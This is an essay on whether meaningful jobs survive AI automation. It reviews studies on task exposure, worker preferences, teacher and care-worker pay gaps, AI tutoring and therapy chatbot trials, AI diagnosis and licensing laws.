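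*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of job satisfaction and meaning with two sets of estimates of how exposed each occupation is to automation. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and less meaningful. That pattern disappears in the 2023 estimates, which account for large language models. AI now threatens the tasks of teachers and therapists, among others.

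Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied individual tasks in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* because averages for whole occupations hide differences between tasks. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from 22 occupations on 33 questions, such as whether a task felt pointless or gave them freedom. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks in the same way. They used an index based on patents to find the tasks that AI was most likely to perform or speed up.

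Seven of the 33 ratings differed between tasks that were more and less exposed to AI. The more exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, personal contact, relationship building and social connection. For example, an art director's basic layout design was more exposed, and counselling students about academic and personal problems was less exposed. None of the five questions about pointlessness showed a difference large enough to meet the study's criteria, so AI exposure doesn't seem to be concentrated in pointless work.

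The result for creativity is the least certain. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the ratings from human workers, they confirmed the other six differences but not the one for creativity. They also counted differences as small as 0.1 points. A patent index is also a better measure of what inventors are working on than of what employers will buy. The evidence that AI reaches tasks people enjoy and control is stronger than the evidence that it reaches the most creative ones.

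Workers would prefer AI to take the pointless tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) found that workers' wish to hand a task to AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the task's pointlessness score. Workers also thought AI would need less human help with such tasks. One nurse found it highly purposeful to order and interpret diagnostic tests, but less meaningful to record patients' medical information and vital signs. The study uses the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ranjit and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

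Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a separate survey of 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. On average, workers favoured automating 46.1 percent of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 percent. Some said they would gladly use AI for repetitive work or project management, but not to create content.

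These preferences were only weakly related to what AI could do. Shao and colleagues asked AI experts to judge how well existing systems could handle each task, and found a correlation of 0.17 between those judgements and what workers wanted. Workers tended to be less keen to automate the tasks they enjoyed, with a correlation of −0.28. When the researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products could do, 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers didn't particularly want to automate. The experts were judging the AI of early 2025, so AI can probably now do many more of the tasks that workers want to keep.

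### Would managers protect enjoyable work?

Workers rarely decide which tasks their employer automates, but managers may care whether their staff enjoy their work. To test how much, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to act as managers and assign projects to either a person or an AI system (*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*). Participants knew how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy the project compared with her usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

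In the first experiment, participants treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth about 3.5 points of enjoyment. With an AI that was 10 points more accurate, they would typically choose the person only if she would enjoy the project at least 35 points more than her usual work. They cared more about sparing people unpleasant projects than about giving them enjoyable ones. In the second experiment, a point of accuracy was worth 3.0 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and 6.1 when they were high.

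A manager with these preferences would keep some people whom a manager focused only on profit would replace, because the worker's enjoyment makes up for part of the AI's lead in quality, g. But the participants weren't spending their own money or competing with firms that cared only about results. As AI becomes more accurate, it would also take more enjoyment to keep a person in the job, and the enjoyment scale only goes up to 100.

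Managers may also leave such decisions to AI. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, and most gave some weight to the worker's enjoyment. But when the stakes were high, 11 gave it so little weight that they would almost always choose the more accurate worker. A hospital that let one of those models assign its writing would probably replace even a writer who loved the work once AI made slightly fewer mistakes.

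## Will schools and families keep paying for human teachers?

Schools will probably keep paying for an adult in the classroom, because children need someone to look after them and keep them working even when software gives the lesson. Private tutors are at greater risk, since AI already prepares people for at least one major exam about as well as tutors do. Teachers' willingness to accept low pay does little to protect either group. American teachers earn about a quarter less than comparable graduates, but the meaning they find in their work probably explains only a small part of that gap.

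### Why the pay gap is not a meaning discount

In 2025, American public school teachers earned 25.2 percent less a week than comparable graduates in other professions, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The teacher pay penalty remained high in 2025*. The institute, a left-leaning think tank, puts the gap at 14.5 percent after counting teachers' better benefits. The average gap is smaller across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, where primary and secondary teachers earn 9 to 17 percent less than graduates in general, according to the OECD's *How much are teachers and school heads paid?*

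A meaning discount of 25 percent would be five or six times what workers in general say they would give up. Meaning is also an unlikely explanation because the pay gap between teachers and other graduates has grown so much. It was only 6.1 percent in 1996. Over the next three decades, teachers' weekly pay fell by 6.2 percent after inflation, while other graduates' pay rose by 28.8 percent. The gap grew because public pay failed to keep up, surely not because teachers came to care four times as much about their work.

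Other public employees have a similar gap. The Economic Policy Institute's *Teacher pay* page gives an average of 17.2 percent for all state and local government staff, including bus drivers and office workers, compared with private employees of similar education and experience. Subtracting that from the teachers' 25.2 percent leaves 8 percentage points for everything specific to teaching. This is a rough guide, because the figures cover different years and the average for public employees includes teachers.

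Bargaining power also affects pay. Public employees with strong collective bargaining rights earn 14.3 percent less than their private counterparts, while those with none earn 22.5 percent less. The teacher pay gap ranges from 10.4 percent in Rhode Island to 40.7 percent in Colorado and is largest in states that won't pay what adequate schools cost, according to School Finance 101's *Teachin’ Penalty Blues (Compared to What?)* (2026). Differences in how rewarding teaching is presumably don't explain this variation between states.

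Teachers may accept some of the pay gap in exchange for amenities other than meaning. Weekly figures avoid comparing a school year with a full calendar year, but parents with children at home still value a long summer break. Brookings' *What should we pay teachers?* notes that job security can also justify lower pay.

The pay gap is also hard to interpret because it depends on who goes into teaching. The Economic Policy Institute adjusts for education and experience, but a drama graduate and an engineer with the same level of degree can expect very different pay outside teaching. If teachers would have earned less than the average graduate in another job, they are giving up less than the gap suggests. In 2024 the gap was 36.4 percent for men and 21.5 percent for women, according to the institute's *The teacher pay penalty hit a record high in 2024*. The gap is more likely larger for men because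 male graduates can earn more elsewhere than because men are more devoted to teaching.

Unfilled posts are perhaps the best evidence that part of the pay gap isn't a discount teachers accept for meaningful work. A school that can't fill its posts is offering less than the next suitable teacher would accept. *How the U.S. Teaching Profession Compares to Global Peers* (Sparks, 2026) reports from OECD data that teacher shortages are a problem around the world. In Maryland, 4 percent of teaching posts are empty, which leaves nearly 1,600 classrooms without an experienced teacher.

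University teaching doesn't have to pay badly. According to the OECD's *How much are academic staff in tertiary institutions paid?*, academics earn about as much on average as other graduates, but junior staff earn 18 percent less and senior staff 50 percent more. Some junior academics may accept low pay in the hope of a professorship, much as Smith thought young lawyers did.

### What teachers would trade for pay

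In *Preferences, Selection, and the Structure of Teacher Pay*, Johnston (2025) asked teachers to choose between job offers with different pay and working conditions, and linked their choices to data on how effective they were. He used the results to work out which mix of pay and conditions would make teachers happiest, keep the most of them or raise pupils' achievement. He found that schools were relying too little on salary for all three aims.

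Highly effective teachers usually had the same preferences as their colleagues, except that they cared more about performance pay. A school that holds down salaries therefore can't assume its best teachers will stay because they love the job.

Teachers seem to value what their jobs offer besides salary. In a 2024 survey described by Snyder (2026) in *OECD Education at a Glance 2026*, 75 percent of American lower secondary teachers were satisfied with their terms of employment apart from salary, but only 39 percent with their salary. Satisfaction with pay ranged from 13 percent in Portugal to 74 percent in the Netherlands. Only 26 percent of the American teachers thought society valued their profession highly. Teachers who judge a wage by its fairness might therefore accept a smaller pay discount.

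### Can AI teach as well as a person?

AI can improve learning when teachers decide how to use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier years.

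In exams taken without AI, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when Li and colleagues compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. These estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals running from almost zero to more than 0.5. For comparison, they cite a median improvement of 0.10 from trials of programmes for schoolchildren.

Every class still had its instructor, so the trial can't show how students would do without one. But it suggests that AI can take over some of the help people give outside class. Instructors liked having something to answer questions in the evening, when no teaching assistant was available, and one instructor had fewer students at office hours. Universities might cut teaching assistants' hours long before they cut lecturers.

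Other trials compare AI with human teaching more directly. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions exam used by many American graduate schools. Learning gains from AI and human tutors differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which the study counted as equivalent. A difference within that margin could still matter to an ambitious applicant. But the AI tutors had little guidance on how to teach, and the researchers expect better instructions to improve them.

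In a trial in undergraduate physics, students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from classes built around active problem-solving. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises that trial and contrasts it with one in high-school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. In the mathematics trial, pupils with a fairly unrestricted AI assistant did better than pupils without AI during practice, but worse on a later exam when no one could use AI. A version with safeguards based on teachers' advice reduced the harm, but the trial didn't show that pupils learned more with it than without AI.

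How students use AI also affects how much they retain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those who used AI scored higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the advantage remained for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. A conscientious student can choose to use AI as a tutor without supervision, but many 13-year-olds would need an adult to insist on it.

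People can also check what the AI tells pupils. The LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi tested this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. The AI drafted each message in a maths chat, and a human tutor revised it until she would be happy to send it herself. These pupils then solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those whose tutors worked without AI. The trial was small and exploratory, and it supports tutors working with AI rather than AI working alone. But if checking a draft takes less time than writing a message, each tutor can teach more pupils, and a company may need fewer tutors.

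An AI tutoring company could gain many customers without human tutors losing as many, because many families can't afford a human tutor and their children would otherwise revise alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compares revising alone with using Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at about 16.

### What parents pay a school for

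A schoolteacher provides at least four services. She instructs pupils, which includes explaining, setting work and marking it. She also supervises them to make sure they do the work themselves, motivates them, and has custody of them, keeping them safe while their parents are elsewhere. The trials mainly test instruction, and a graduate preparing for the GRE needs little else. The parents of a six-year-old need all four services.

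Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, has separated these services. Pupils learn academic subjects from an app for two hours a day and spend the afternoons in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The adults, called guides, don't plan lessons or mark homework. Their job is to "make every student feel valued and motivated", according to company material quoted in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026).

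Alpha has automated instruction but still charges up to $75,000 a year. Henry (2026), in *A $40,000-per-year AI school with no teachers is opening in Oklahoma*, reports that its Oklahoma campus costs $40,000, nearly double the fee at the state's next most expensive private school. Parents who pay this much are willing to do without conventional teachers, but they are also paying for guides, workshops, a building and the company of other children. Some want the AI itself; one mother, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that using AI well might be the most important skill of the future.

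These parents are also unusual. Alpha has only about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses, so it can fill its places with families who are especially keen on the idea, as Waymo could with its first passengers. The fees aren't evidence of a human premium either, because parents who choose Alpha may believe that its software teaches better.

Alpha's results so far are mixed. The school promises that children will learn twice as fast as their peers, and Arshad reports that 42 percent of its pupils met that goal in both maths and reading. Pupils who missed it may still have learned faster than average. But only 37 percent of pupils who started in the bottom half nationally in maths met the maths goal. Randolph reports in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that researchers consider the science behind the model far from settled.

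Public schools will be a harder test of Alpha's software. More than 2,600 pupils at public schools in Texas and South Carolina now use it. Those schools can't remove pupils who struggle, and they don't offer the prizes that Alpha uses to motivate pupils on its own campuses. Houston is trying the software in two schools, where pupils spent more time on it than planned and had less time for other activities.

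University students seem happy to have AI alongside a human teacher. In Li and colleagues' end-of-course survey, 16 times as many students said the AI tools had improved their education as said they had made it worse. When asked what they disliked or would change, 23.5 percent of those who answered wanted to use AI more regularly in the course, 8.6 percent wanted less of it and 3 percent asked for continued human support. About four in ten students responded to the survey, and all of them still had a human instructor, so they had little reason to ask to keep one.

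People object more firmly to automation when it involves young children. Friis and Riley found a moral objection to automated childcare, but it applies most directly to looking after children rather than teaching them, so a school could respect it by employing guides instead of teachers.

### The arithmetic of a class

A teacher's wage covers a whole class, which changes the condition for keeping her job. Suppose she could earn $40 an hour in an equal job without special meaning, and accepts 5 percent less because she likes teaching. She costs $38 an hour and has 25 pupils. AI lessons would cost 20 cents per pupil, or $5 for the class, but the school would still need an adult in the room. If a guide earns $20, the full cost of the alternative, c, is $25. The teacher keeps her job if

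38 ≤ 25 + p − g

so the human premium must exceed the AI's lead in quality by at least $13 an hour. Spread over the class, that is 52 cents per pupil. Even if the AI lessons became free, the guide would still cost $20, and the teacher would need only 72 cents per pupil. A private tutor who also charges $38 and competes with AI at $1 needs $37 from a single family.

The protection depends on class size. If one guide could look after 50 pupils, the adult cost for every 25 would fall to $10. With free AI lessons, a teacher of 25 would then need $1.12 per pupil, which is still modest, but a school that chose guides would employ half as many adults. Those who remained might not earn a teacher's salary, and any who had most liked explaining things would miss doing so.

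The AI's lead in quality over a human teacher could differ between pupils in the same class. The AI may do better than a teacher with a keen reader who works through the app alone, but much worse with a boy who has fallen two years behind and stopped trying, because the lesson doesn't help him until someone persuades him to start it. A school that has to teach both has a reason to keep a teacher who can notice the difference, even if it buys the software.

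### Governments as the buyer

Most parents never decide whether to pay for a teacher, because the government decides for them. For a state school, the human premium is whatever officials and voters will spend to have a person teach, which may be more or less than parents would pay. European Union countries spent 9.7 percent of their public budgets on education in 2024, and staff were the largest cost, according to ETUCE's *New European Commission report confirms attracting and retaining teachers requires both fair pay and better working conditions*. A finance minister looking for savings would be interested in a system that needed fewer teachers.

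Governments also set fixed pay scales, so a teacher usually cannot compete with software by accepting lower pay. But teachers' willingness to work for low pay may still help a government hold down the whole scale.

The rules on who may teach could matter more than the price of AI. A law that requires a certified teacher in every class protects teachers' jobs even when a guide costs half as much, while one that requires only a responsible adult protects the guide's job instead. Officials in several American states have already had to consider this difference. Churchill (2026) reports in *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* that Alpha repeatedly failed to win approval for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. An official in Utah worried that its guides would act more like "a life coach" than a teacher, and a board member in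 North Carolina thought two hours was too short for the required subjects.

Texas rejected Alpha's application to run a public charter school as well, but later made most of Alpha's campuses there eligible for vouchers, which let families spend public money on private schools. If vouchers spread, families' preferences will matter more, and schools without conventional teachers will be able to enroll children whose parents couldn't otherwise afford them.

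A government could reduce its number of teachers without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty as teachers retire. Snyder reports that across the OECD, 21 percent of primary teachers and 25 percent of secondary teachers were 55 or older in 2024, so a school system could shrink its workforce considerably in ten years this way. Where teacher shortages are severe, AI may first take over lessons that no qualified teacher was available to give.

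### Classroom teachers and private tutors

The deciding term in the survival condition for classroom teachers is c, the cost of the alternative. It can't fall close to zero while children need an adult in the room, and its level depends largely on government rules about certification and class size. The human premium needed to preserve the job is small when a whole class shares it. Classroom teaching is therefore likely to remain paid work for people. It is likely to pay a living wage where the law still requires a trained teacher, but the pay is much less certain where the law requires only a guide.

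For private tutors, the deciding term is p. AI is already cheap and nearly as good as a good tutor for at least some exam preparation, and one family has to cover the tutor's whole wage. A tutor who sells explanations and practice questions will struggle to charge a premium of $37 an hour, but one whose pupil won't open a book unless she is sitting beside him has a better chance, because his parents are paying her to get him started.

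## Will patients keep paying for human care and therapy?

Patients will probably keep seeing human doctors and nurses, mainly because the law requires a licensed professional and because sick people need someone nearby. Jobs in talking therapy are less secure. Most people choose a person to comfort them when the choice costs nothing, but they often rate an AI's written replies as kinder than a person's. Care workers tend to earn less than comparable workers in other fields, and their attachment to the work probably explains only part of the difference.

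### Why care work pays less

The best-known estimate of this "care penalty" comes from *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre 2001; journal version 2002). Using data on 10,670 young Americans between 1982 and 1993, the paper compares what people earned in care jobs with what the same people earned in other jobs. It defines care work as a face-to-face service that develops someone's health, skills or character, which includes the work of therapists, doctors, nurses, teachers and childcare workers.

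Following the same people over time removes much of the ability bias in ordinary wage comparisons. England and colleagues found that care work paid women 10 percent less and men 5 percent less than other work, after adjusting for education, experience and the demands of the job.

Those figures are close to what Dutch women and men said they would give up for work that benefits society, so a meaning discount could account for most of the average penalty. But it explains the differences between care jobs poorly. Women in childcare earned 41 percent less than predicted from their skills, while nurses earned more than predicted, even though nursing is one of the jobs people find most meaningful.

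Part of the childcare figure reflects women who look after other people's children at home along with their own. They save on childcare and travel, an amenity that has little to do with meaning. Even so, women who did childcare for an employer earned 26 percent less than predicted. Doctors also seemed underpaid, but nobody in the sample was over 35, so many were probably still in training.

England and colleagues doubt that altruism fully explains the pay penalty in care work, because every job attracts people who like it. Scientists, for example, enjoy discovery, and racing drivers enjoy danger. If most workers accept somewhat lower pay for work they like, altruism could explain the penalty only if care workers accepted an unusually large cut.

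England and colleagues' second explanation is that employers and the public undervalue work done by women. When they didn't adjust for the share of women in each job, the penalty rose from 10 to 12 percent for women and from 5 to 8 percent for men, so low pay across female-dominated jobs accounts for 2 or 3 percentage points. They suspect the true effect is larger, which is plausible but hard to test. They reason that people associate care with mothers, who do it unpaid, and mistake patience and empathy for natural gifts.

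Money is also short because many of the people who most need care can't pay for it, and the relatives, insurers or taxpayers who pay instead may not pay enough. The economist William Baumol described a related problem in 1967. A factory can make more goods per worker every year, but a therapist still needs an hour to give an hour of therapy. For her pay to keep up with the factory worker's, the price of a session has to rise relative to the price of goods. If those paying for therapy won't accept the higher price, her pay falls behind.

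Budgets may explain why people in care industries earn less even when they don't look after anyone. In an interview with the Stone Center (2023), a research centre on inequality, Nancy Folbre reported that managers and professionals earn significantly less in care industries than in business services. A hospital's finance manager, for example, may value its mission but doesn't comfort patients.

Later research has mostly confirmed the penalty without settling its cause. Budig, Hodges and England, in *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, again found that care workers earn less than people with comparable skills and job demands. Folbre (2015), in *Informal and Formal, Unpaid and Underpaid*, describes two British studies with similar results but more sceptical conclusions.

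Nurses' pay suggests how a job can escape the penalty. England and colleagues point out that demand for nurses grew as the population aged and as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, paid for their services. Nurses also need a licence, which limits competition for their jobs. These conditions have more to do with who pays for the work and who may do it than with how much nurses enjoy it.

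### Diagnosis and prescribing

AI is already better than general doctors at some difficult diagnoses, at least in testing. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before it settles on a diagnosis. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

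The researchers tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Doctors got 36 percent right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. The system also ordered fewer unnecessary tests.

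The doctors in the study were generalists, and hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study therefore shows that AI can beat the doctor a patient sees first, which matters for general practice, but it did not test AI against the specialists or teams who would normally make the diagnosis. It was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would be healthier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft and a Boston hospital have begun a study of real patients.

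A written case also leaves out some of what nurses do. A simulated patient's file already contains the relevant facts, and the system only has to ask for them. On a ward, a nurse may be the one who notices that a man who was chatting at breakfast has gone quiet and grey. AI can help her interpret the change once someone or something has noticed it.

AI prescribing is no longer confined to simulations. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state. A doctor approves each of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks only a weekly sample. The cost of the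 AI service (c in the condition for keeping a job) therefore falls as the state requires less checking.

### How well do therapy chatbots work?

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through a clinical trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half got the chatbot and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that average symptoms fell by 51 percent for users with depression and 31 percent for those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in the eating disorder group.

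Users also rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. But the trial compared Therabot with a waitlist, so we can't tell from it whether a therapist would have done better.

A larger trial did include human therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani and her colleagues tested a chatbot called Kai on university students in distress. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, 995 students took part, and after 12 weeks those using Kai scored 2.17 points lower on the anxiety scale than those in group therapy. Depression was similar in the two groups.

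Kai's lead over the waiting list was 2.15 points, almost the same as its lead over group therapy, so group therapy had done essentially nothing for anxiety by that stage. A therapist who saw each student alone would be harder for Kai to outperform. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a further analysis of conversational AI and group therapy, found that neither had a significant effect on post-traumatic stress.

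Other results are less consistent. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a London trial that gave the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. Their depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points, compared with 2.59 for patients without it, but only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* compares the technique of AI and human therapists. It comes from Limbic, which sells AI for mental health care. In the study, 227 people had a live session with an ordinary language model, a model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic concludes that AI can match and exceed the best human performance. However,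 the scores measure how well a session followed good practice, and a patient may not get better after a well-conducted session.

Chatbots also need human staff. Staff in the Therabot trial stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The chatbot Kai has a human support team on call day and night, according to EurekAlert!, a research news site.

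The cost of this help depends on how much of it a chatbot needs. Therabot's 106 users spent about six hours each on the app. If each of the 28 interventions took a $60-an-hour clinician a full hour, they would add less than $3 to the cost of each hour of use. Someone also has to find the conversations that need attention, and having a clinician spend ten minutes reading each hour of conversation would add another $10. A therapist who wants $60 an hour but accepts 5 percent less for meaningful work costs $57, so a closely supervised chatbot would still be far cheaper.

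### Who seems to care more?

People often prefer the AI's words but like to believe that a person wrote them. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), GPT-4 and trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line replied to people describing good or bad experiences, and readers rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale. Readers rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' when they didn't know who had written them, and 0.38 points higher when the replies were labelled as AI or human.

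In terms of the survival condition, the AI's lead in quality, g, was 0.83 points, and the human premium, p, offset 0.45 points of that lead. The premium was much larger than in the computer games experiment, but still too small to put the volunteers ahead. However, the readers were judging messages to somebody else, and crisis volunteers usually talk to callers instead of writing to them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value an empathetic reply more when they think a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote every reply, but some were labelled as human. People found those replies more empathetic and supportive than the ones labelled as AI, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the human had used AI. A therapist who lets AI draft her messages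 to clients may therefore lose some of the premium for human care, even if the messages improve.

Whether people choose a human matters more to a therapist than how they rate a message. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and say whether they wanted a reply from a person or an AI. Participants chose a person 58 percent of the time, though about a quarter of them chose AI for most of their situations. When the replies arrived, participants found the AI's more empathetic and felt more heard by it.

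That is a weak preference for humans. People chose the AI 42 percent of the time when both replies were free, and they would presumably choose it more often if the human reply cost $57. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI's lead shrank when they used carefully selected human replies, so a skilled therapist might close the gap. The human helpers, like the game designers, were strangers to the people choosing.

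Rubin and colleagues came closer to measuring how much people value a human reply. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for one when a chatbot would have answered at once. This suggests a real premium, though waiting for a message is a smaller sacrifice than paying for therapy. Willingness to wait may also depend on how urgently someone needs an answer. Therabot's users turned to it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, when few therapists are available.

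### Do people switch, or use both?

More people are turning to AI for emotional support, according to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, but that doesn't necessarily mean therapists are losing clients. Nearly three-quarters of the chatbot Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. Dartmouth researchers estimate that for every available provider, 1,600 Americans have depression or anxiety. At 25 sessions a week, a therapist would need more than a year to see each of them once. With so many people untreated, chatbots could serve millions before therapists had empty appointments.

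There are signs that some people will switch to chatbots. About three in ten students in the Kai trial wanted therapy at the start, and that share dropped during the study, according to Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a blog about the trial. Those who changed their minds may have felt better and no longer needed a therapist, or they may have decided that the chatbot was enough. Therapists lose potential clients either way, but only the second explanation is a reason to worry about the students.

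AI may also keep people in therapy. Medical Device Network reports that patients who used an AI tool from Limbic alongside ordinary treatment attended 42 percent more sessions and had a 25 percent higher recovery rate. If the tool caused the extra attendance, it created work for therapists, but patients keen enough to use it might have attended more anyway. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* reports that Kai's researchers think it is best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

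Trials that give away a chatbot can't show what people would pay for it, but specialised therapy apps may struggle to charge much anyway. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot. Depression scores fell with both chatbots, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The trial was too small to prove that they work equally well, but a user who already has ChatGPT has little reason to buy a specialised app.

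Insured clients pay only part of the price of a human therapist. Suppose the therapist's $57 session costs the client $15 and her insurer $42, while a chatbot costs $1. The client needs to value the therapist only $14 more than the chatbot to choose her. The insurer pays $42 for each session, and could save money by making the client try the chatbot first or by raising her share of the fee. As with state schools, demand for human workers then depends heavily on how much extra the payer will spend on them.

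### Laws that keep a person in charge

In some places, a company can't legally replace a therapist with AI, even if clients would prefer it. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for support such as notes and scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. California's milder law, in force since January 2026, bans AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence but leaves people free to use them.

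The Illinois law stops clinics from replacing therapists with AI, but it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A woman in Chicago can still cancel her appointments and talk to a general chatbot about her divorce instead.

Liability also keeps people in these jobs. If a doctor misses a cancer, the patient can sue and the medical board can take away her licence. A hospital that relied on AI alone would have to bear more of that risk itself or persuade the AI company to accept it. McGurk and Khachaturov call such work "accountability labor" and describe the floor under it as legal rather than economic. That floor doesn't depend on doctors being better than AI, but legislators can remove it.

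Requiring a doctor's signature can also keep doctors involved without protecting many of their jobs. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, but could approve 100 AI consultations in the same time. The law would still require a doctor's approval for every patient, but a clinic with a fixed number of patients would need only a fifth as many doctors. McGurk and Khachaturov warn of "liability laundering". A doctor who approves cases too quickly to check them may be there mostly to take the blame.

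### Who would get the extra money?

Even if families pay more for a human carer, the carer may not receive the extra money. Suppose an agency charges $30 an hour for a carer to keep an elderly man company, and pays the carer $16. His daughter would pay $5 more to have a person instead of a machine. If plenty of people will do the job for $16, the agency can raise its price to $35 and keep the extra $5. If a public programme pays a fixed rate of $30, neither the agency nor the carer gets the $5.

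Nurses and therapists are in a stronger position because their licences limit the competition. A hospital that has to hire registered nurses can't just hire whoever will accept $16, so nurses have a better chance of bargaining for part of any premium. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work. Without a licence or a union, many of them could do the work that customers most want a person to do and still earn very little.

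### Therapists, doctors and nurses

For doctors, c determines the outcome. AI advice is cheap, but as long as the law requires a doctor's approval, the cheapest legal alternative to a doctor is another doctor who uses AI. Doctors should therefore keep doing this work for pay well above a living wage. The number of doctors needed will depend on how much checking regulators require, and Utah has started to require less.

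The same term decides the outcome for nurses, because patients need someone physically present. Suppose a nurse who accepts $45 an hour looks after five patients, and a hospital could replace her with a care assistant at $20 an hour and AI at $1 an hour. If the care were equally good, keeping the nurse would cost an extra $24 an hour, or $4.80 per patient. Many patients would surely pay that when seriously ill, but they rarely get to choose. Minimum staffing rules for licensed nurses will protect her pay more than patients' stated preferences will.

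Therapists depend more on p, because their clients can legally talk to a chatbot at home instead. A therapist who mainly teaches breathing exercises to mildly anxious students will find it hard to justify $57 an hour. One who treats trauma has better prospects, since no one has yet shown that AI can do that work. So does a therapist whose clients come back because she has known them for years.

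## Can artists and musicians still earn a living beside AI?

People will keep making art and music beside AI, because many already do it for little or no money. Artists may accept larger pay cuts for their work than any other group, but this willingness does more to keep art being made than to support artists financially, and fewer will probably earn a living from it. Illustrators and composers whose clients don't care who did the work are most at risk. Live performers and artists with a following are safer, because their customers want something AI can't copy.

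### Who counts as an artist

The number of people who make art is a poor guide to how many live from it. *National Survey of Artists* (Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) cites government figures showing that about half of American adults make art, perform or write creatively, but artists are only 1.6 percent of the labour force. The survey itself counted 18 percent of adults as artists. To qualify, a person had to be a current or former professional, teach an art or carry on a tradition learned from elders. They also needed an audience beyond their friends and family, and recognition as an artist from someone outside that circle.

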